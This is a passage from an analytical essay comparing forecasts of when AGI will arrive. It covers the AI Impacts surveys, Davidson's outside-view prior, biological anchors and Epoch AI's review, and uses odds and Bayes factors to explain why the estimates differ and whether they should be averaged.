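| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | HLMI | Science continues undisrupted | 30%* | 22%* | 2047 |
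| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Every occupation | None stated | Just under 10%* | – | 2116 |
| Adamczewski's reanalysis | 2024 | HLMI and every occupation, combined | Mixed | – | – | 2073 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2024 | HLMI | Science continues undisrupted | 35%* | 30%* | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2024 | Every occupation | None stated | – | – | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | None stated | 15%* | – | 2057* |
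| Metaculus, harder question | 2026 | A set of tests, one with a robot | None stated | Over 50%* | – | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | TED-AI | Little deliberate slowdown | At least 35% to 65%* | – | – |

The AI Futures Project's range is a lower bound because it covers only the years before 2028. The medians differ even more than the probabilities do, because the succession-style models put so much of their probability in later centuries.

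### Earlier comparisons

Karnofsky's essay put three numerical forecasts next to each other and then gave his own.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Davidson | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | Over 10% | About 50% | About two-thirds |

He listed the survey and the biological anchors as probability estimates. Instead of averaging Davidson's figures with them, he put those figures under a separate heading about the burden of proof, meaning how much evidence it should take to persuade someone. He concluded from Davidson's work that nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI arrives soon, because AI has a short history and fast-growing investment. His own estimate of two-thirds for 2100 fits this separate treatment of Davidson's figures.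 The survey and the biological anchors average 75% for that year, and giving Davidson's 20% only about 15% of the weight would bring the average down to two-thirds.

Karnofsky said he had simplified the targets into one set of probabilities. He was mainly interested in AI that could automate science, and he thought every target in his table was at least that demanding, so the probabilities were, if anything, too low for that kind of AI. He also disclosed that he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, which had produced many of the reports he relied on.

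*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written for a challenge run by Training for Good, found his probabilities reasonable in light of those reports. That supports his inference from the reports, but it is much weaker evidence that the reports are right.

Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) made a more formal comparison for Epoch AI in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*. They collected five forecasts from explicit models and five based on people's overall judgement. The judgement-based forecasts came from Karnofsky, Cotra, Metaculus, the 2022 AI Impacts survey and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records. Eight Epoch staff members then rated how much they trusted each forecast.

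| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (50% of the model weight) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Davidson (28% of the model weight) | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Weighted average of five models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Weighted average of five judgements | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

The average of the five models depends heavily on who weights them. One staff member gave biological anchors 83% of the weight and Davidson 8%, while another gave them 14% and 43%. With the listed probabilities, the first person's weights give an average of about 41% for 2050, and the second person's give about 16%.

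Epoch AI concluded that inside-view models give earlier dates than outside-view models, and that people's overall judgements tend to be earlier still. It suspected that most of these people were extrapolating from recent progress in machine learning, using information that none of the models contained.

Some of the figures in Epoch AI's review are rough reconstructions. A reader on LessWrong noticed that the review had entered Karnofsky's "more than 10%" by 2036 as exactly 10%. Epoch AI then dropped that estimate and fitted a curve to his other two, which gave 24% by 2030. Someone who believed the chance was 24% by 2030 would be unlikely to describe it as "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch AI warns that it expects the curve to miss important parts of Karnofsky's view.

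### Where the gap comes from

The gap between Davidson's 8% and the 2023 survey's 30% is easier to split up in odds than in percentages. 8% means odds of 8 to 92, and 30% means odds of 30 to 70, which are 4.9 times as high. Each possible cause of the gap can then be treated as a factor that multiplies the odds.

The difference in targets can't explain the gap, because HLMI is harder to reach than AGI and a shared definition would widen the gap. Nobody has asked the same researchers about both, so the size of that effect is unknown. The survey's odds for 2036 are about four times as high for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, as for automating every occupation, and that difference is nearly as large as the whole gap. The survey asks when machines "could be built" to do any occupation, so deployment shouldn't account for the later dates for occupations, although Sarma and colleagues describe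 full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The forecasts differ more when both are conditioned on AGI not having arrived by the end of 2026. Davidson's becomes 3% to 5% and the survey's becomes 22%, so the survey's odds are between five and nine times his. Davidson's forecast falls more because six of its sixteen years have passed, compared with about three of the survey's thirteen, and because training runs have used up his computing-power trials so quickly.

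Survey framing also has a large effect. Adamczewski published the raw answers from the people AI Impacts asked for probabilities, which can be used to estimate that group's median probability for 2036.

| 2023 question | Median of people who gave probabilities | Average of people who gave probabilities | Published curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2036 | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| Every occupation by 2036 | Under 1% | 8% | Just under 10% |

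These are straight-line estimates between the answers for ten and twenty years. For every occupation, the median answers were 0% within ten years and 2% within twenty. The people who gave years instead of probabilities averaged about 37% for HLMI. One survey can therefore support almost any figure from below 1% to 37%. The median respondent's 16% for HLMI is within Davidson's range of 1% to 18%.

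That range partly explains the gap. Davidson's estimate differs from the published survey curve by a factor of 4.9, which falls to about 2 with his high inputs and rises to more than 40 with his low inputs.

The remaining cause is the evidence that Davidson deliberately left out. More than half of the gap, measured by the ratio of odds, existed before ChatGPT. The 2016 survey implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, and the odds of 20% are nearly three times the odds of Davidson's 8%.

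Much of the disagreement must therefore have another source. The researchers surveyed in 2016 knew how the systems of the time worked and may have seen good reasons for optimism in them. They may also have given little thought to how rarely ambitious research projects succeed within a few decades. The survey didn't ask for their reasons.

### How strong the missing evidence would have to be

Davidson included an appendix on how someone might update his result with other evidence. In his summary, he calls the combined estimate an "all-things-considered judgment", but he considered only what fits within his framework.

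Davidson's later model of AI speeding up its own development is a good reason not to quote the 8% as his overall view of when AGI will arrive. That model, which the AI Futures Project used in its November update, doesn't translate into a probability for 2036.

Bayes' rule shows what it would take to get from his prior to the other forecasts. It multiplies the odds by a number called the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 than if it doesn't:

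new odds = old odds × pr(evidence | AGI by 2036) / pr(evidence | no AGI by 2036)

Evidence that is 4.5 times more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't would raise the probability from 8% to 28% (odds of 8 to 92 become 36 to 92), close to the survey's figure. Reaching 50% would require evidence that is 11.5 times more likely.

Those factors apply to an estimate made at the end of 2020. At the end of 2026 the starting probability is lower, so reaching the same final probabilities takes more evidence.

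| Starting probability | Bayes factor needed for 28% | Bayes factor needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (end of 2020) | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| 5% (end of 2026, $100 billion training run in 2036) | 7.4 | 19 |
| 3% (end of 2026, $1 billion training run in 2036) | 13 | 32 |

No probability can exceed 100%, which limits how large these Bayes factors can be. If progress like that of the past few years had a 1 in 5 chance of occurring in a world without AGI by 2036, its Bayes factor can't exceed 5. A factor of 19 would require that chance to be about 5% or lower.

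There is a further difficulty. "No AGI by 2036" includes AGI in 2040, and a world heading for AGI in 2040 would probably look much the same in 2026 as one heading for it in 2035. Davidson's central forecast puts 8% on AGI by 2036, another 5% on the years up to 2060, and 87% on later dates or never. Suppose the evidence can't distinguish the first two groups from each other but is k times likelier in either of them than in the third. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then

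8k / (8k + 5k + 87)

This probability reaches 28% when k is about 5.6, and 50% only when k is 29. It stays below 8/13, or about 62%, however large k gets. Evidence that AGI is coming within a few decades can fairly easily raise a forecaster's estimate from 8% to the survey's figure. Raising it much above 50% takes evidence about the next ten years in particular.

### Whether progress since 2021 is that strong

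Davidson's prior puts most of its probability on AGI being more than eighty years away, or impossible. Few people in 2021, asked to imagine such a world, would have predicted that within five years general-purpose AI systems would write software and complete tasks that take a skilled person hours. This is the main argument for a large Bayes factor, though such a world is still possible if these abilities have little to do with the remaining obstacles.

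The trend also rests on more than test scores. Sarma and colleagues think that some inputs to forecasts do help predict progress, since computing trends follow from hardware economics, investors have their own money at stake, and the gains from making models larger have been fairly regular. The more recent estimates that AI is speeding up AI research bear more directly on 2036, because if AGI were a century off, there would be less reason to expect much of a speedup now.

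However, the people best placed to judge this progress have changed their views less than the argument suggests they should. Epoch AI's curve for the 2022 survey implies about a 20% chance of HLMI by 2036, and the December 2024 round implies about 35%. Treated as a Bayesian update, that change corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 2, over a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. The LEAP panel's views also changed little. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in both 2025 and 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale measures importance to society rather than how close AGI is, so this is only indirect evidence that the panelists hadn't seen anything decisive.

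Experts could be slow to update. The LEAP panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon already look too low, which suggests that the experts' small revisions are partly a mistake.

A more serious objection is that the progress so far might be uninformative about what is still missing. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews survey, 19.4% thought current methods are enough for AGI and another 26.2% thought they might be, while more than half thought a fundamental breakthrough is necessary. If the majority is right, better systems built with current methods would appear whether the breakthrough comes in 2033 or 2090, so their Bayes factor for the date of AGI is close to 1. The survey is too small to settle who is right, but a forecaster who gives even odds that a breakthrough is necessary can't treat the progress as overwhelming evidence.

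Someone who starts from Davidson's 8% and then updates on the size of recent investment also risks counting the same growth twice, because the 8% already allows for fast growth in researchers and computing power. The abilities AI systems gained from that investment are new evidence, but the spending itself largely isn't.

A factor of 4 or 5 for the years since 2021 seems defensible. It requires only that progress this fast would have been fairly surprising, with a chance of about 1 in 5, if AGI weren't coming by 2036. But as of the end of 2026, that factor raises an estimate of 3% or 5% to between 11% and 21%. Reaching 50% would take a factor of 32 from 3%, or 19 from 5%, and factors that large are much harder to justify from general progress. They depend mostly on whether AI really is accelerating its own development, and the best measurements of that come from a single company.

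A forecaster can also reach a high probability by rejecting the starting point. With N = 50, the top of the range that Davidson thought defensible, the calendar-year model alone gives a 12% probability of AGI by 2036, calculated from the end of 2020. Some of the researchers surveyed in 2016 may have disagreed with Davidson in this way, without having stronger evidence than he did.

### Whether to average the estimates

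Averaging the 8% and 30% estimates, which gives 19%, would count the prior twice if the researchers began with something like Davidson's base rate and then adjusted it for what they knew about AI. In that case, 30% is a posterior that already takes the prior into account.

The effect is clearest with the geometric mean of the odds, which Epoch AI used to combine people's judgements. Averaging 8% and 30% this way gives 16%. This reduces the Bayes factor from 4.9 to its square root, 2.2, so the forecaster has discounted the evidence heavily without finding anything wrong with it.

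Epoch AI avoided this problem by describing its models as "prior-forming" and its judgements as "posterior-forming", and publishing a separate average for each. It did not combine the two averages, 2089 and 2045, into one date. The distinction matters for Samotsvety's forecast. Epoch AI reports that the team's dates had moved much earlier since its previous forecast, largely because its members had shifted from outside-view to inside-view models. They had considered the outside view and decided to rely on it less, so averaging their forecast with Davidson's would partly reverse that decision.

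It is less clear that survey respondents have done the same. Karnofsky saw signs that AI researchers "aren't thinking too hard about the matter", and the large effects of wording suggest that many of them have no settled probability. If they ignored base rates, their 30% isn't a proper posterior and may well be too high. Even then, treating their answers as evidence would be better than averaging. This means asking how much more likely researchers would be to give such answers if AGI were near than if it were not. The 20% from 2016 is some reason to think they would sound fairly optimistic either way, in which case their answers would be only weak evidence that AGI is near.

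Agreement between these forecasts is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they are not independent. A LessWrong reader who wanted Epoch's review to account for this pointed out that Karnofsky and Cotra influence each other through conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety already draw on biological anchors. The reader saw "a severe echo chamber effect" and therefore gave much more weight to full outside views such as Davidson's. The reader is right that the forecasts are related, and someone averaging them shouldn't treat these four as independent. But a shared source of information may still be good, and the links between the other forecasts don't make Davidson's estimate better informed.

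Unlike the forecaster in his thought experiment, Davidson did not work in isolation. He thanks Cotra, Karnofsky and Grace, who leads the surveys, for their comments, and Adamczewski, who later reanalysed the 2023 survey, for checking the calculations. He also says that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable probability of AGI by a given year to constrain his inputs, adjusting each in light of the other. This is sensible, but it lets other opinions about AGI timelines influence the prior.

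A better argument for keeping some weight on the outside view is that inside-view models share assumptions nobody has been able to test, chiefly that more computing power and better performance on programming tasks will lead to general ability. If these assumptions are wrong, several models that seem to confirm one another will all fail. This has happened on a smaller scale with a model of when people will be able to simulate a whole human brain. Epoch AI's staff gave it only 3% of the weight in their review, partly because its forecasts of computing power had already turned out wrong.

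Epoch AI justified averaging its models on similar grounds, since each model's weight can stand for the chance that its assumptions hold. This works for rival theories of how AI will develop. Davidson's model isn't quite one of those, as his prior could be perfectly reasonable even if Cotra is right about computing power. It makes more sense as a fallback, for use when the inside-view models have nothing to say:

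probability = r × inside-view forecast + (1 − r) × outside-view forecast

Here r is the chance that the inside-view models are informative. Suppose they give 50% for 2036, and the outside view as of the end of 2026 gives 4%. A forecaster who puts r at 70% gets 36%, and one who puts it at 40% gets 22%.

This is still an average, but its weights now have a meaning that people can debate. It is appropriate for a model's raw output, but someone's final judgement may already include the same discount, as Halstead's forecast for an automated coder did. Applying it again would count the doubt twice.
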